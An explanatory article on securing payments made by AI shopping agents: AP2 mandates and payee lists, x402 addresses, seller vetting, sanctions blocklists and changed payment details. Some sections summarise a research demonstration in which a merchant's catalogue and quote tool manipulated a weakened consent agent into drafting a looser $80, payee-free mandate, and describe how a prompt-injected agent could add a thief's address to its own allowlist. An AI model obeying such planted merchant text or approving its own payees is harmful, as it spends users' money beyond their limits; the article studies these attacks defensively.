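The mandates in this example contain two lists of shops, and the list of allowed payees gives the user more protection. Under AP2's *Checkout Mandate*, the merchant itself checks the list of allowed merchants, so a user who set only that list would be relying on each shop to refuse orders it isn't allowed to take. A dishonest shop could skip the check and accept the order. The credential provider checks the list of allowed payees, and it doesn't gain a sale by approving a payment to Shop C.

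AP2 doesn't require either list. AP2's *Agent Authorization* makes all constraints optional, and a payment mandate without an allowed-payee constraint permits any payee. Some wallets have the same weakness when their list is empty. The verifier must treat any constraint it doesn't recognise as failed, so a misspelled one stops the payment, though the verifier can ask for the user's direct approval instead.

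In AP2's *Payment Mandate*, each seller entry has a unique identifier, a name and, optionally, a website. The definition doesn't specify who assigns the identifier, and the short example of an allowed-payee list contains only a name and a website. The credential provider must reliably connect "shop_b" to the account that will receive the money. Otherwise, a thief using the name Shop B might pass the check. AP2 also has a sample for x402 payments, but the standard seller entry has no field for a blockchain address. An agent that pays this way therefore needs another trusted record that links the shop to its address.

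Units need the same care here as in a wallet's caps. AP2 defines the maximum as a whole number of cents, but a short example in the same document gives a maximum of 100.50. If a developer followed that example and wrote 50.00 for a $50 limit, a verifier that expected cents might read it as 50 cents and refuse the $46 camera.

The $50 limit applies to one purchase, and AP2 has separate constraints for repeat purchases and a total budget. Without those constraints, the agent must not sign a second purchase under the same open mandate unless it has a receipt showing that the first one failed. But AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* allows the credential provider to reject overlapping purchases without requiring it to. A compromised agent might therefore buy the camera for $46 from both shops and spend $92. A short expiry reduces this risk, and AP2 recommends the shortest period that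 lets the agent finish its task. Its sample mandates last one hour.

The checks also apply only if the shop uses AP2. AP2 is an optional extension of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a common format for sales between shops and agents. UCP (2026) requires a shop to sign its checkouts and refuse any order without a checkout mandate, but only when both the shop and the agent's platform list the extension. An owner who wants every purchase to pass the payee check has to configure the agent's software to refuse any payment that doesn't use AP2.

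### A valid mandate with the wrong limits

Even if every check works, the mandate may contain conditions the user never wanted. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated an attack in which a merchant's catalogue led to a mandate with an $80 limit and no fixed payee, although the user had set the limit at $50.

No complete public deployment of AP2 existed at the time, so the researchers built their own test system. Its shopping agent consisted of several smaller agents. One of these, the consent agent, compared each proposed mandate with the user's request and was supposed to raise an alert if the amount exceeded the user's limit or if a restriction the user had asked for was missing. In the demonstration, the user asked for one camera at no more than $50 and planned to be away during the purchase.

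The attack depended on a software update that had weakened a rule in the consent agent's instructions, so that the agent accepted differences from the user's request whenever the circumstances seemed to justify them. The merchant's catalogue supplied a justification, claiming that a $50 purchase might need up to $80 of "authorization headroom" and that the payee would be settled at checkout. The merchant also controlled a tool that the agent used to get price quotes, which returned a range of $50 to $80 and no payee. The agent's software turned this into a mandate with a maximum of 8,000 cents and no allowed-payee constraint.

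The consent agent raised no alert. The trusted surface showed the user a camera expected to cost $50 and described the $80 ceiling and unrestricted payee as leeway to complete the checkout, and the user approved the mandate. The merchant then charged $80 for the same camera, and the agent signed the purchase. The signatures were valid and the amount was within the mandate's limit, so the credential provider had no reason to refuse.

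The user lost $30 because of the higher ceiling. The missing payee list caused no further loss, because the money went to the merchant whose camera the user had agreed to buy. But the mandate would also have allowed a payment of up to $80 to a different seller.

Aviv and colleagues say the attack fails if any step is missing, and its requirements are hard to meet. It needs the weakened instructions, a merchant who controls both the catalogue and the quote tool, and a user who approves an $80 ceiling after asking for $50. They also list influence over the shopping agent's software releases as one of the attacker's capabilities, but note that a merchant could exploit an existing weakness. They give no success rate, so the demonstration shows that the attack can work on one test system, but not how often it would succeed against a commercial one.

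AP2's security argument has a weak point because the shopping agent drafts the constraints that are meant to limit it. AP2 assumes that developers cannot prevent prompt injection, treats every agent as a potential attacker, and relies on the constraints to limit the damage if an agent makes a bad choice. An attacker who influences the shopping agent early enough can loosen those constraints before the user signs. A valid signature proves that someone approved the contents of the mandate and that nobody altered them afterwards, but not that the list of sellers, or its absence, was what the user wanted.

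Under the proposed remedy, developers should treat the consent agent's instructions as versioned software, with a record of every change, and put the alert rule in fixed code outside the model. The agent may use a merchant's text to learn a price or fee, but never as a reason to raise a limit or remove a restriction. The tool's output should have a fixed format. Before signing, the trusted surface should display the exact maximum and say plainly when there is no payee restriction. It should reject a mandate if the maximum exceeds the user's limit, or if there is no payee restriction and the user has not explicitly agreed to that.

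The check at the trusted surface is probably the most valuable of these measures because it works regardless of what caused the bad mandate, but it must get the user's limit from somewhere other than the agent. In the camera example, if the agent reports the user's $50 limit as $80, a draft mandate for $80 will pass. The user could instead enter $50 and choose Shop A and Shop B directly on the trusted surface, which would then compare the agent's draft with those entries. A company could store its supplier list there in advance. This would give the user a little more to do, but the agent would no longer set its own restrictions.

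### Marketplaces and processors as shared payees

A correct list can permit far more sellers than it has entries. On a marketplace, independent sellers supply the goods, but the marketplace often takes the payment in its own name. If the user in the camera example replaced Shop B with a marketplace of 5,000 sellers, the list would still have two entries but would permit 5,001 sellers. Any of the 5,000 could sell the agent a counterfeit camera for $49, and the payment would pass the payee check.

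In one of the five ways of deploying AP2 that Aviv and colleagues analyse, the agent deals with a single marketplace identity, and the marketplace chooses the seller internally. The signed records therefore identify the marketplace, even if a hidden seller set the price or failed to send the goods. This makes disputes harder to resolve, because the records may not show who was responsible.

Payment processors can cause the same problem on cards. Some small sellers accept cards through a processor's account instead of their own, and the charge may show the processor's name followed by the seller's. If an issuer matched only the processor's name, a card locked to one craft shop would work at every shop that used the same processor. The owner can test for this by trying a small purchase from another seller that uses the processor.

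Some systems let the owner narrow the permission:

| Method | What identifies the seller | How to narrow it on a marketplace |
|---|---|---|
| Category rule | A four-digit business code | Not possible |
| Merchant-locked card | A merchant number or name | Only if the marketplace's sellers have their own numbers or names |
| Stripe's token | A Business Network ID | Add an identifier for the individual seller |
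| AP2 mandate | An identifier, a name and perhaps a website | List the exact items the agent may buy |

Stripe's optional "external_id" field can limit a token to one seller's account on a larger platform. The field is empty in Stripe's sample token, so a developer who copies the sample for a platform would get a token that identifies only the platform. AP2's item list can work in a similar way if the marketplace gives each seller's listing its own identifier. However, the marketplace performs that check itself, and the user has to know which listing to approve before the agent starts shopping.

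Approving a whole marketplace may still be reasonable if it screens its sellers and refunds bad purchases. Its limit should then reflect its least trustworthy seller, which may mean $20 for the marketplace and $50 for Shop A. A single AP2 mandate can't set both limits with the standard constraints, because the amount range applies to every payee on the list. The user would need to sign a separate mandate for each limit or use a separate card, with its own cap, for the marketplace.

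## Checking a seller before approving it

Even a wallet that enforces its list perfectly will pay a thief if the owner has approved one. Before adding a seller, the owner has to vet it by checking whether the business exists and who owns it, whether the account or address belongs to it, whether paying it is lawful, and whether it delivers what it sells. Good evidence on one of these points is often little help with the others.

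Suppose a company wants to buy credit reports, and its agent proposes four new sellers:

| Seller | Exists | Owns the account | Lawful to pay | Delivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A genuine company, but with a thief's account number on the invoice | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A registered company that takes orders and sends nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A reliable supplier whose owner is under sanctions | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
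| A competent seller using an invented company name | No | Yes | Unknown | Yes |

The company can't answer the legal question for the last seller because sanctions apply to people and organisations, and it doesn't know who is behind the invented name.

### The business and its owners

Companies usually confirm that a seller exists during supplier onboarding, the procedure a finance department follows before adding a supplier to its payment system. The supplier fills in a form with its legal name, registration number, tax number, owners and bank details. An employee looks up the supplier in the official register and compares the details there with those on the form. Careful companies also phone the supplier on a number not taken from the form and have a second employee approve the new entry in the payment system.

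The register shows that a company with this name and number exists, when it was founded and who its directors are. It doesn't show that the form came from that company, because anyone can copy a public registration number. The telephone call catches this. Some registers also record whatever a company files without verifying it, and a listed owner may be acting for somebody else. A thief can register a real company too, so a firm founded last month with no trading history should have a lower spending cap, even if its papers are in order.

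The bigger problem for an agent is the cost. If an employee paid $40 an hour spends half an hour on the checks, they cost $20, as much as 500 x402 payments at the recent average of about four cents each. That is reasonable for a supplier the agent will use every day, but not for a single web page. Many x402 sellers also identify themselves only by a web domain and a payment address, so the employee has no company to look up.

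### Names on bank accounts

Bank name-matching is meant to catch the first seller in the table. In the UK, the service is called Confirmation of Payee. When a customer sets up a payment, their bank sends the recipient's name and account number to the recipient's bank, which checks the name against the account and reports a match, a close match or no match. Sometimes the check is unavailable. After a close match, the customer sees the actual name on the account. The customer can usually go ahead with the payment whatever the result.

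An agent's owner has to turn that warning into a rule. A sensible rule would add the seller to the list after a full match, send a close match to a person and refuse everything else. The software should also compare the name with the one in the company register. If it takes the name from the invoice, a thief can supply a name and an account number that match each other.

The EU's equivalent, Verification of Payee, checks whether the payee's name matches the IBAN, and banks in the euro area have had to offer it since October 2025. Business customers can opt out of the check when they submit many payments together. An agent that pays invoices in batches may therefore pay accounts that nobody has checked, unless the company checks each account when it first adds the supplier.

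The UK's published results mostly concern coverage. Grant Thornton's *Balancing risk and trust* says around 400 payment firms have to offer the service. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Fraud prevention is key during International Fraud Awareness Week* reports that over 320 organisations do, covering more than 99% of the firms that use Faster Payments, the UK's system for instant transfers. The regulator has also enforced the requirement. Its *Fraud victims get £243 million back* reports that it fined Bank of Ireland UK in February 2026 for missing the deadline.

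How much fraud the check prevents is less clear. The regulator credits it with helping to prevent fraud and misdirected payments. Plenitude Consulting's *Final APP scam performance data released by PSR* reports losses of £145 million in the first half of 2024 from scams in which the victim sends the money, 18% less than a year earlier. But that total doesn't separate the effect of name-matching from other changes in what banks and thieves did. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) assessed the UK's rules on refunding victims and publishing fraud data, not Confirmation of Payee. There is even less evidence on the effect of the EU's scheme, which is about a year old.

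A match proves only that the bank holds an account under that name. The check would not stop a thief who registered a company with a name close to a real supplier's and opened an account for it. It can also fail for an honest seller, such as one that trades under a name other than its legal one or collects payments through a processor's account. The result applies only to the account checked, on the day of the check, so the owner needs another check if the seller later changes its account.

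### Linking a web domain to a blockchain address

A blockchain address has no name attached, so there is nothing for a bank to match. The buyer can instead ask the seller to prove that the same party controls both its web domain and the address:

1. The buyer sends the seller a random number.
2. The seller publishes the address and the number on its website, or in its domain's DNS records, the public settings that tell other computers where to find the site.
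3. The seller uses the address's private key to sign a message containing the domain, the blockchain, the random number and an expiry date.
4. The buyer's software reads the published entry and checks the signature. The random number prevents the seller from reusing an old proof.

The published entry does more to protect the buyer's money than the signature does. Without the entry, a thief could sign a message claiming his own address belonged to the seller's domain, and the signature would be valid. Without the signature, a thief could publish a respected company's address on his own site. Payments would then go to the company, so the thief would gain no money directly, but he could claim its payment history as his own.

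To check a supplier's bank account, finance departments often send a small random amount, such as 37 cents, and ask the supplier how much arrived. A correct answer suggests that the supplier can see the account. This test doesn't work on a public blockchain, because anyone can look up the amount.

In an x402 purchase, the seller's server supplies the payment address, so a copy of the address on the same server adds little protection against a break-in, because an attacker who controls the server can change both. A DNS record is safer if the seller manages its domain through a separate account. Some honest sellers can't prove that they control an address by signing with its private key. If a seller receives its money at a cryptocurrency exchange, the exchange holds that key. A seller that quotes a new address for each request would have to sign every quote with one long-lasting key that the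 buyer had already checked.

Even a complete proof doesn't identify the business behind the domain. If the real seller uses "harbourcredit.example", a thief can register "harbour-credit.example", connect it to his own address and pass every step. The buyer has to get the correct domain from a source the seller's web page can't influence, such as a signed contract or the telephone call during onboarding.

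### Sanctions screening

Whether a payment is lawful can depend on what the seller sells, whether it has a licence and where the two parties are. Payment software can check only a small part of this automatically, mainly whether the recipient is on a sanctions list. The best-known is the Specially Designated Nationals list, which OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, maintains. It names people and organisations, and includes blockchain addresses for some of them.

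Privy's *Sanctions screening for x402 payments*, a guide from a company that provides wallets to app developers, shows how to turn those addresses into a blocklist. The developer downloads the addresses at least once a day and stores them in separate sets for Solana and for Ethereum-compatible blockchains. When an agent asks to sign an x402 payment, Privy's policy engine looks up the recipient, given in the authorisation's "to" field, and refuses to sign if the address is in the set. A refusal overrides any rule that would allow the payment, and the engine also refuses any type of request that no rule covers.

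The blocking rule can stop working without anybody noticing. Each signing request includes a description of the message's format, and Privy's condition applies only if that description is identical to the one in the rule, including the order of the fields. If the two differ, the engine treats the condition as false, the blocking rule does nothing, and a broad "allow" rule would let the payment through. Privy's solution is to tie the "allow" rule to the same format, so that a mismatch disables both rules and the engine refuses the payment by default.

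That doesn't help if somebody deletes the set of addresses. Every condition that refers to a deleted set becomes false, so the blocking rule stops working while the "allow" rule continues to approve payments. An allowlist in the same engine would refuse every payment if its set were deleted. Privy advises developers to create an alert for a missing, empty or unexpectedly short set, and to test the rule with a listed address. Without a test, a blocking rule that never works looks the same as one that has had nothing to block. The owner can test safely by adding one of their own addresses to the list and trying to pay it.

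Privy says this blocklist protects only wallets with the policy attached and, like any address blocklist, misses newly generated addresses. It also checks only the direct recipient, so it misses money that reaches a sanctioned person through an intermediary. To catch these indirect links, Privy recommends adding a specialist screening service, such as Chainalysis or TRM.

The buyer also needs to know who owns the seller, because US rules prohibit dealing with a company if sanctioned people own half or more of it, even if the company itself isn't on the list. The third seller in the table could therefore pass checks of its address and company name. To find the problem, the buyer would have to know the owner's name and search for it. Name searches also produce false matches when people share a common name, so somebody has to review the results.

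### Whether the seller delivers

The second seller in the table is an example of a purchase scam, in which the victim pays for something that never arrives. This is the most common payment scam in the UK, making up 73% of cases in the figures Plenitude Consulting summarises. Name-matching does little against it when the account belongs to the person taking the order, and the same is true of a domain-to-address proof.

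The most direct way to check a seller is to place a trial order whose correct answer the company already knows. For example, the company could buy a credit report on itself and compare it with its own accounts. This would expose a seller that sends nothing or makes up its data. But one success isn't strong evidence, because a seller that cheats on one order in ten would pass a one-order trial 90% of the time and a 20-order trial about 12% of the time. Cheap sellers are the easiest to test thoroughly, since 20 orders cost 100 USDC at 5 USDC per report but only 20 cents at one cent per request.

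These percentages hold only if the seller cheats at random. A patient thief would deliver every small order and steal the payment for a large one, which no number of small trials would detect. A seller could also recognise the test, for instance because the company was asking for a report on itself. Trials on several subjects, from an account with no visible link to the company, are harder to recognise. References from other customers and records of past disputes cover a longer period than a trial. However, a thief can invent references, and reputation systems for sellers have a similar weakness.

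Delivery is also the question an agent can most easily collect evidence on after approval. If a person answers the first three questions and sets a low cap, the agent can compare a sample of later purchases with a second source and report the differences. The company can then raise the cap for a seller with a good record.

### Checks by acquirers and shopping platforms

A buyer who pays by card benefits from checks already made on the merchant. Before a merchant can accept Visa cards, it needs approval from an acquirer, the bank or processor that handles its card payments. Visa (2024) requires acquirers to verify the merchant's registration and its directors' identities, find out who owns it, and screen it against sanctions lists. For an online merchant, the acquirer must also list the web addresses the merchant sells from and verify that those domains are registered to the merchant.

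The acquirer's required checks include reviewing the merchant's goods, delivery methods and return policy, and looking for copied or template websites with no real customers. The acquirer must also consult a file of merchants that other acquirers have dropped. According to Visa, its version, the Visa Merchant Screening Service, shows whether any acquirer ended its contract with a merchant for one of a set of defined reasons. A match doesn't automatically bar the merchant. The new acquirer has to confirm that it is the same business, ask the previous acquirer what happened, and make its own decision.

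Acquirers have good reason to check merchants carefully, because Visa holds them responsible for losses their merchants cause. If a shop takes orders and disappears, its customers reclaim their money through chargebacks and the acquirer may have to pay. But acquirers design the checks around their own risk. An acquirer can accept a doubtful merchant and hold back part of its revenue as a reserve, which protects the acquirer without improving the merchant's goods. The buyer can see that the shop takes cards but not the conditions attached to its approval.

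Visa's onboarding checks include the merchant's domains but not its blockchain addresses. So if a shop accepts both cards and x402, its acquirer's approval is evidence about the business and the domain, but the buyer still has to check the address. A seller that accepts only x402 may never have dealt with an acquirer, and the checks that the protocol assigns to the x402 facilitator cover the payment, not the business.

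Shopping platforms add another set of checks. Visa's marketplace rules, as reproduced by Peach Payments, require the acquirer to ensure that a marketplace's retailers undergo adequate due diligence. Chris Jones, a payments consultant, considers platforms the most practical protection for now (Vorniceanu, 2026). Amazon, eBay and Airbnb check a seller's identity, registration and payment flows when it joins and monitor it afterwards. By contrast, fraudulent shops that appeared in ChatGPT's recommendations had only needed to be in the web index. Jones also points out that PayPal automatically enrolled millions of existing merchants for sales through AI services, treating membership as a sign that they were legitimate. This is only as reliable as PayPal's original checks, some of which may be years old.

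### Visa's Agentic Directory

Jones argues that the payments industry has worked mostly on proving to merchants that agents are genuine, and very little on proving to agents that merchants are. He describes Visa's Agentic Directory as the closest thing to a solution. Visa (2026) announced in June 2026 that the directory would list agents and merchants that it "has verified as legitimate participants in agentic commerce".

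The announcement doesn't explain what a merchant has to do to join the directory, what Visa verifies or how it removes a merchant. In November 2026, Visa's main page on agentic commerce didn't mention the directory. The registration steps in Visa's developer documentation are for agents, which a developer has to register so that Visa can validate their signatures. According to Jones, membership determines whether agents on Visa's infrastructure will deal with a merchant at all. That would make the directory a very large allowlist, but Visa's announcement doesn't say this.

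Two other Visa programmes, which are easy to mistake for merchant vetting, test whether a company's systems work with AI agents. Merchants use Agent Score to find out whether agents can navigate their websites, so a well-built fraudulent shop could presumably score highly. Companies use Agentic Ready to test whether they can recognise and process payments from agents. The Paypers' *Visa extends Agentic Ready to acceptance* reports that Visa opened it to merchants and acquirers with more than 140 participants, and describes tests of payment handling rather than of a merchant's honesty.

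Until Visa publishes its criteria, an owner should treat a directory entry only as a reason to consider a seller for approval. The entry may well reflect the acquirer's useful checks on registration, ownership and domains, but the owner can't tell whether Visa has examined anything more, such as the seller's delivery record.

### Who pays when a bad seller gets through

With so many parties involved, it's often unclear who should pay if an agent buys from a fraudulent merchant. Six banks addressed this in *Building Trust in Agentic Commerce*, a set of principles they published in September 2026. The banks are ASB Bank, Bank of America, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, ING and NatWest. The principles are voluntary and have no timetable (InfoCom, *Έξι τράπεζες προτείνουν πέντε αρχές για ασφαλείς αγορές μέσω agentic AI*, 2026).

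The banks propose that all parties help resolve a dispute, and that liability depend on where the risk or error entered. They report that merchants expect more disputes and chargebacks for reasons outside their control. For example, an honest shop might deliver exactly what an agent ordered, then lose the payment because the agent misunderstood its user. Under the banks' proposal, it would be more natural for the agent's provider to bear that loss.

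Customers also don't know whether they will be protected or whom to approach if something goes wrong, according to the paper quoted in The Straits Times' *AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks, banks warn*. The banks also warn that an agent may type card details directly into a website or steer a user towards a payment method with weaker protection. Either could make a purchase from a bad seller harder to reverse.

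The principle is harder to apply to a fraudulent merchant. Suppose an acquirer approves a fake shop, a shopping assistant recommends it and a company's employee adds it to the agent's list. All three let the shop through, and each can blame the other two. Merchants disagree about who should be liable when an agent's purchase is disputed. In a survey about a disputed £2,000 purchase, reported by The Green Sheet's *News From the Wire*, 24% of merchants said liability would depend on the circumstances, 21% favoured sharing it and 18% would hold the AI vendor responsible.

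The banks want an auditable record of the customer's instructions, identity check and intention, which would at least help show where an error began. For a recipient list, an owner can similarly record who proposed each seller, what evidence they relied on and who approved it. The Paypers' *Six global banks publish agentic commerce principles* reports that the banks plan a further paper on putting the principles into practice. For now, an owner should assume that existing card, bank and contract rules will decide who bears a loss, and that an x402 payment may leave only the seller to claim from.

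### How the mix of candidates affects the list

Even a check with a known error rate can produce a good list or a bad one, depending on who applies. Suppose a check catches 90% of malicious sellers and wrongly rejects 10% of honest ones. These figures are only illustrative, but they make the arithmetic easy to follow. The company runs the check on 1,000 candidates:

| | 5% of candidates malicious | 50% of candidates malicious |
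|---|---|---|
| Malicious candidates | 50 | 500 |
| Honest candidates | 950 | 500 |
| Malicious sellers approved | 5 | 50 |
| Honest sellers approved | 855 | 450 |
| Malicious share of the approved list | 5 of 860 (0.6%) | 50 of 500 (10%) |

The check is equally accurate in both columns. It approves 10% of malicious candidates and 90% of honest ones, so it always divides the ratio of malicious to honest sellers by nine. A ratio of 1 to 19 becomes 1 to 171, while a ratio of 1 to 1 becomes 1 to 9. If each malicious seller could take $20 before anyone noticed, the company could lose $100 to the five approved in the first case and $1,000 to the 50 approved in the second.

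If half the candidates are malicious, the check would have to catch about 99.5% of them, instead of 90%, to bring the malicious share of approved sellers back down to 0.6%. A second check with the same error rates would leave 5 malicious sellers among 410 approved, or 1.2%, but only if the two checks' errors were independent. If both checks rely on the company register, the same shell company would pass both.

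A person could also review the sellers that the check rejects. In the first case, 95 of the 140 rejected sellers are honest, so the review would recover many good ones. In the second case, only 50 of the 500 rejected sellers are honest, so the review would take much longer for each good seller recovered and give the reviewer many more chances to approve a thief.

An attacker can move a company from the first column towards the second by proposing more sellers. If the company started with 950 honest candidates and 50 malicious ones, an attacker who added 900 more fake sellers would make half the candidates malicious, and the approved list would again be 10% malicious. These fake sellers are Sybil listings, identities that one party creates to look like independent sellers. If each had a 10% chance of approval, independent of the others, 20 of them would give the attacker an 88% chance of getting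 at least one onto the list.

A buyer should consider how hard each check is for an attacker to pass, as well as how many malicious sellers it catches. Software can create domain-to-address proofs for hundreds of cheap domains in an afternoon. Sellers with several years of accounts and a bank account in their own name are much harder to produce in bulk. The buyer can also control where its candidates come from. If employees and existing suppliers propose them, a thief can't raise the share of malicious candidates just by publishing more web pages.

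## Adding, changing and removing entries

A list of approved sellers needs updating when sellers change banks, move to new payment addresses or close. Each edit gives a thief a chance to get his own address onto the list, where it would pass the wallet's check. Changes to existing entries are the most dangerous, because the company already trusts the seller and may be paying it large sums.

### From request to first payment

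Suppose a company's agent finds Harbour Credit, a seller of credit reports, and requests its approval. An employee checks the business and its address, then accepts or rejects the request. The resulting entry might look like this:

```
seller:        Harbour Credit
domain:        harbourcredit.example
blockchain:    Base
address:       0x... (all 42 characters)
cap:           5 USDC per day, 20 after the first delivery
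requested by:  research agent, 2 March
approved by:   finance manager, 3 March
evidence:      company register, phone call, signed domain proof
active from:   6 March
review by:     6 June
expires:       6 September
```

The person who approves an entry should not be the person who requested it. Otherwise, one stolen login or one dishonest employee is enough to add a thief's account. An owner who works alone can still review the agent's requests, but nobody reviews the owner's additions, so the waiting period matters more.

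The waiting period between approval and the first permitted payment gives people a chance to notice an addition they didn't make. Some cryptocurrency exchanges offer such a delay for new withdrawal addresses, and some banks delay or limit first payments to new recipients. The delay only helps if the software immediately notifies somebody who can cancel the entry, and if the wait is longer than any period when nobody is watching the account. If an office closes for the weekend, a 24-hour wait that starts at 6 p.m. on Friday ends before anyone reads the notice. A 72-hour wait ends at 6 p.m. on Monday, which leaves one working day to cancel the entry.

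The waiting period should apply to every edit that lets an agent send money somewhere new or in larger amounts, such as raising a cap. It should also apply to changes to the waiting period itself, because otherwise an attacker would first set it to zero. Removals and lower caps should take effect immediately. For a one-cent payment due the same day, a three-day wait causes more trouble than it prevents. A reasonable substitute is to let the agent pay the new recipient immediately, with a very low cap for the first few days.

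The first payment should be small. In this example, the agent buys one report for 5 USDC, and the company confirms with Harbour Credit, using contact details already on file, that the money arrived. Later payments must use the address stored in the entry, because an address that somebody types or copies again may differ from the one tested.

### Proposing and approving

The agent is well placed to propose entries because it finds the sellers and can collect the evidence. If it could also approve them, the list would not restrict it. An attacker who took control of the agent through prompt injection would need only one extra tool call, to add his address before paying it. A second agent is little better as the approver if both agents read the same web page, since text planted there may persuade both.

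The owner has to enforce this separation through software permissions, because a compromised agent can ignore an instruction not to approve sellers. In its guide to sanctions blocklists, Privy tells developers to give each stored list an owner, who must then sign every update. If a list has no owner, anyone with the app secret (the password the developer's software uses to call Privy) can change it. An allowlist stored the same way needs the same protection, and the owner's signing key should not be on any machine the agent can access.

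The approval request must also reach a person through a channel the agent doesn't control. Circle, for example, emails a confirmation code, which offers no protection if the agent can read the inbox, as it can when it handles its owner's mail. A separate mailbox or an approval app on the owner's phone avoids this problem.

The list software, not the agent, should write the message the approver sees, because an attacker could get the agent to describe the attacker's address as "Harbour Credit, updated account". The software should build the message from the request itself, with the domain, the old address and the new one, and label the agent's explanation as unverified.

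The message should show the address in full. *EthClipper* (2021) demonstrated malware that replaces a copied address with the most similar one from a store of billions. The attack targeted people who confirm payments on a hardware wallet, a separate device that holds the private key, and it relied on them checking only part of the address. Wallet software encouraged this habit. At the time, MetaMask, one of the most popular wallets, replaced 80% of the characters with an ellipsis. People compare 40 random characters badly even when they can see the full address, so it is safer for the software to compare the proposed address with one the seller supplied separately and show the approver whether they match.

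### Changed bank details

In business email compromise, a thief breaks into or imitates a business email account and persuades a company to send money to the wrong place. When impersonating a supplier, the thief often reads a genuine exchange about an invoice and waits until payment is nearly due, then writes as the supplier to say that it has changed banks. The goods, amount and invoice may all be genuine, with only the account number wrong.

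An approved-recipient list stops this payment at first, because the new account isn't on it. The thief therefore needs somebody to edit the supplier's entry, which is what his email asks for. An agent that reads the company's mail and can update supplier records could make the change without any employee seeing the message.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) records 24,768 complaints of business email compromise and losses of $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint. The 2024 figures were lower, at 21,442 complaints and close to $2.8 billion, according to Nacha's *FBI’s IC3 Finds Almost $8.5 Billion Lost to Business Email Compromise* (2025). Only investment fraud cost more in 2025, according to the FBI's *IC3 brochure*. Non-payment and non-delivery, a category that includes sellers who take the money and send nothing, led to losses of $503 million, about a sixth of the losses from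 business email compromise.

These totals cover only what victims reported. They also include other frauds, such as fake orders in the name of a company's own executives, so they overstate the losses from supplier impersonation. Most of the money went by wire transfer, according to CyberScoop (2026), and victims who pay that way cannot get a chargeback.

The standard defence is to call the supplier back on a known number:

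1. The company leaves the old entry in place and holds the requested change.
2. An employee calls the number recorded when the company first approved the supplier, not one from the email or the new invoice.
3. The supplier reads out the new account details, and the employee compares them with the request. If the employee read them out instead, a distracted supplier might simply say yes.
4. A second employee approves the change, and the new account goes through the waiting period and a small first payment.

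A reply to the email is no use as confirmation if the thief controls the mailbox. An incoming call is weak evidence too, because fraudsters now use AI to clone voices, as SecureWorld's *FBI* reports. A thief can also ask the company to update the supplier's telephone number one month and the bank account the next, so that the call to confirm the new account reaches him. The company therefore needs to confirm any new contact number by calling the old one.

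The agent can still spot that an invoice has a different account number, hold the payment and prepare the details for the employee who makes the call.

### Changed x402 addresses

In an x402 purchase, the seller's server includes the payment address in every quote, so a thief can redirect payments without writing to anybody. If he breaks into Harbour Credit's server and changes the "payTo" field, every agent that accepts the quoted address without checking it will pay him.

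The x402 protocol does not prevent a thief who breaks into a seller's systems from putting their own address in the seller's quotes and receiving the payments. Under version 2 of the specification, the facilitator checks that the signed payment matches the seller's current quote, which it does because both contain the thief's address. None of the facilitator's checks compares the address with the seller's domain or earlier quotes. The checks may also be faulty. In *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 major facilitators and found that each broke at least one of eight security rules.

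x402 allows sellers to route each payment differently, so a changed address isn't proof of an attack. x402's *TypeScript v2 Changelog* explains that the "payTo" field can also contain the word "merchant" instead of an address, because a facilitator handling ordinary currency has no blockchain address to quote. The facilitator then works out the payee from the item on sale. An owner who put "merchant" on an allowlist would approve every seller that uses the word. The policy engine should refuse such a quote unless it can get a specific payee identifier from the facilitator.

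The usual remedy is to tie each address to a web domain. *What is x402 Domain Pinning?*, a page from PolicyLayer, which sells this control, describes software that records the first address a domain quotes. If the domain later quotes a different one, the software blocks the payment and notifies a person, who can accept the new address if the change is genuine. That person should check with the seller using contact details already on file, as with a new bank account.

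Automatically recording the first address protects the owner only from later changes. If the agent first visits Harbour Credit after the break-in, the software records the thief's address as the correct one. PolicyLayer lists lookalike domains among the attacks that pinning prevents, but automatic recording wouldn't stop one, because the software would treat "harbour-credit.example" as a new domain and record its address. The owner can prevent both problems by entering the domain and address together at approval, which PolicyLayer also supports, and refusing every domain without a record.

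Tying each payment address to its seller's website is stricter than keeping a plain list of addresses. Suppose the list includes both Harbour Credit and a small data seller. A plain list would allow a payment to the data seller's address even if the quote came from Harbour Credit's website. The money would still go to an approved seller, so this would help a thief only if he controlled that seller. But a thief with one cheap service on the list could collect payments meant for a more expensive one.

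The domain check has to run in software that has access to the web request. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) explains that the signed x402 payment doesn't identify the page the agent is buying. A wallet provider that receives only this message can check the address but can't tell which website supplied it. The paper proposes adding a hash of the complete web request to the signature. For now, an owner needs a domain check in the agent's software or in a separate program that handles its web traffic, and the provider's address list as a second barrier in case an attacker gets past that check.

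A seller that uses a new address for every sale needs another method, because no fixed address can represent it. Fireblocks' *Operating and Production* documents an optional feature in which the facilitator signs the payment options, including the amount and address, with a key published at a web domain. In the sample configuration, each signature lasts five minutes. The address can then change with every quote while the key stays the same. The specification for this feature is still a draft, and a buyer who uses it has to take three precautions:

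- The signature doesn't cover the address of the web page, and the signed quote names the domain where its key is published. The wallet has to check that this is Harbour Credit's domain, or a thief could sign a quote with a key from his own.
- The same server may both sign quotes and publish the key, so an attacker who takes it over could replace the key. The owner should store the key at approval and treat a new one as changed payment details.
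- The wallet has to reject unsigned quotes from this seller. Fireblocks' test program has a separate setting for this, and without it a thief could just leave out the signature.

### Lookalike addresses in a wallet's history

A thief can also get a false address into a payment without contacting the buyer or breaking into the seller's server. In address poisoning, he watches the public blockchain for a payment, generates an address that resembles the recipient's, makes it appear in the payer's transaction history, and waits for the payer to copy it by mistake.

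*Blockchain Address Poisoning* (Tsuchiya, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a thief can plant a lookalike address in a victim's payment history. He can send the victim a tiny amount of a real token from that address. He can create a counterfeit token and record a transfer of it from the victim to the lookalike, in the same amount as the victim's earlier payment. Or he can record a transfer of zero real tokens from the victim to the lookalike, which many token contracts allow without the victim's permission. The second and third methods make it look as if the victim has paid the lookalike address before.

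The thief finds a lookalike address by generating random addresses until one fits. Each extra matching character makes the search 16 times longer. Matching the first four and last six characters takes about a trillion attempts on average. One large group appears to use graphics processors for the search.

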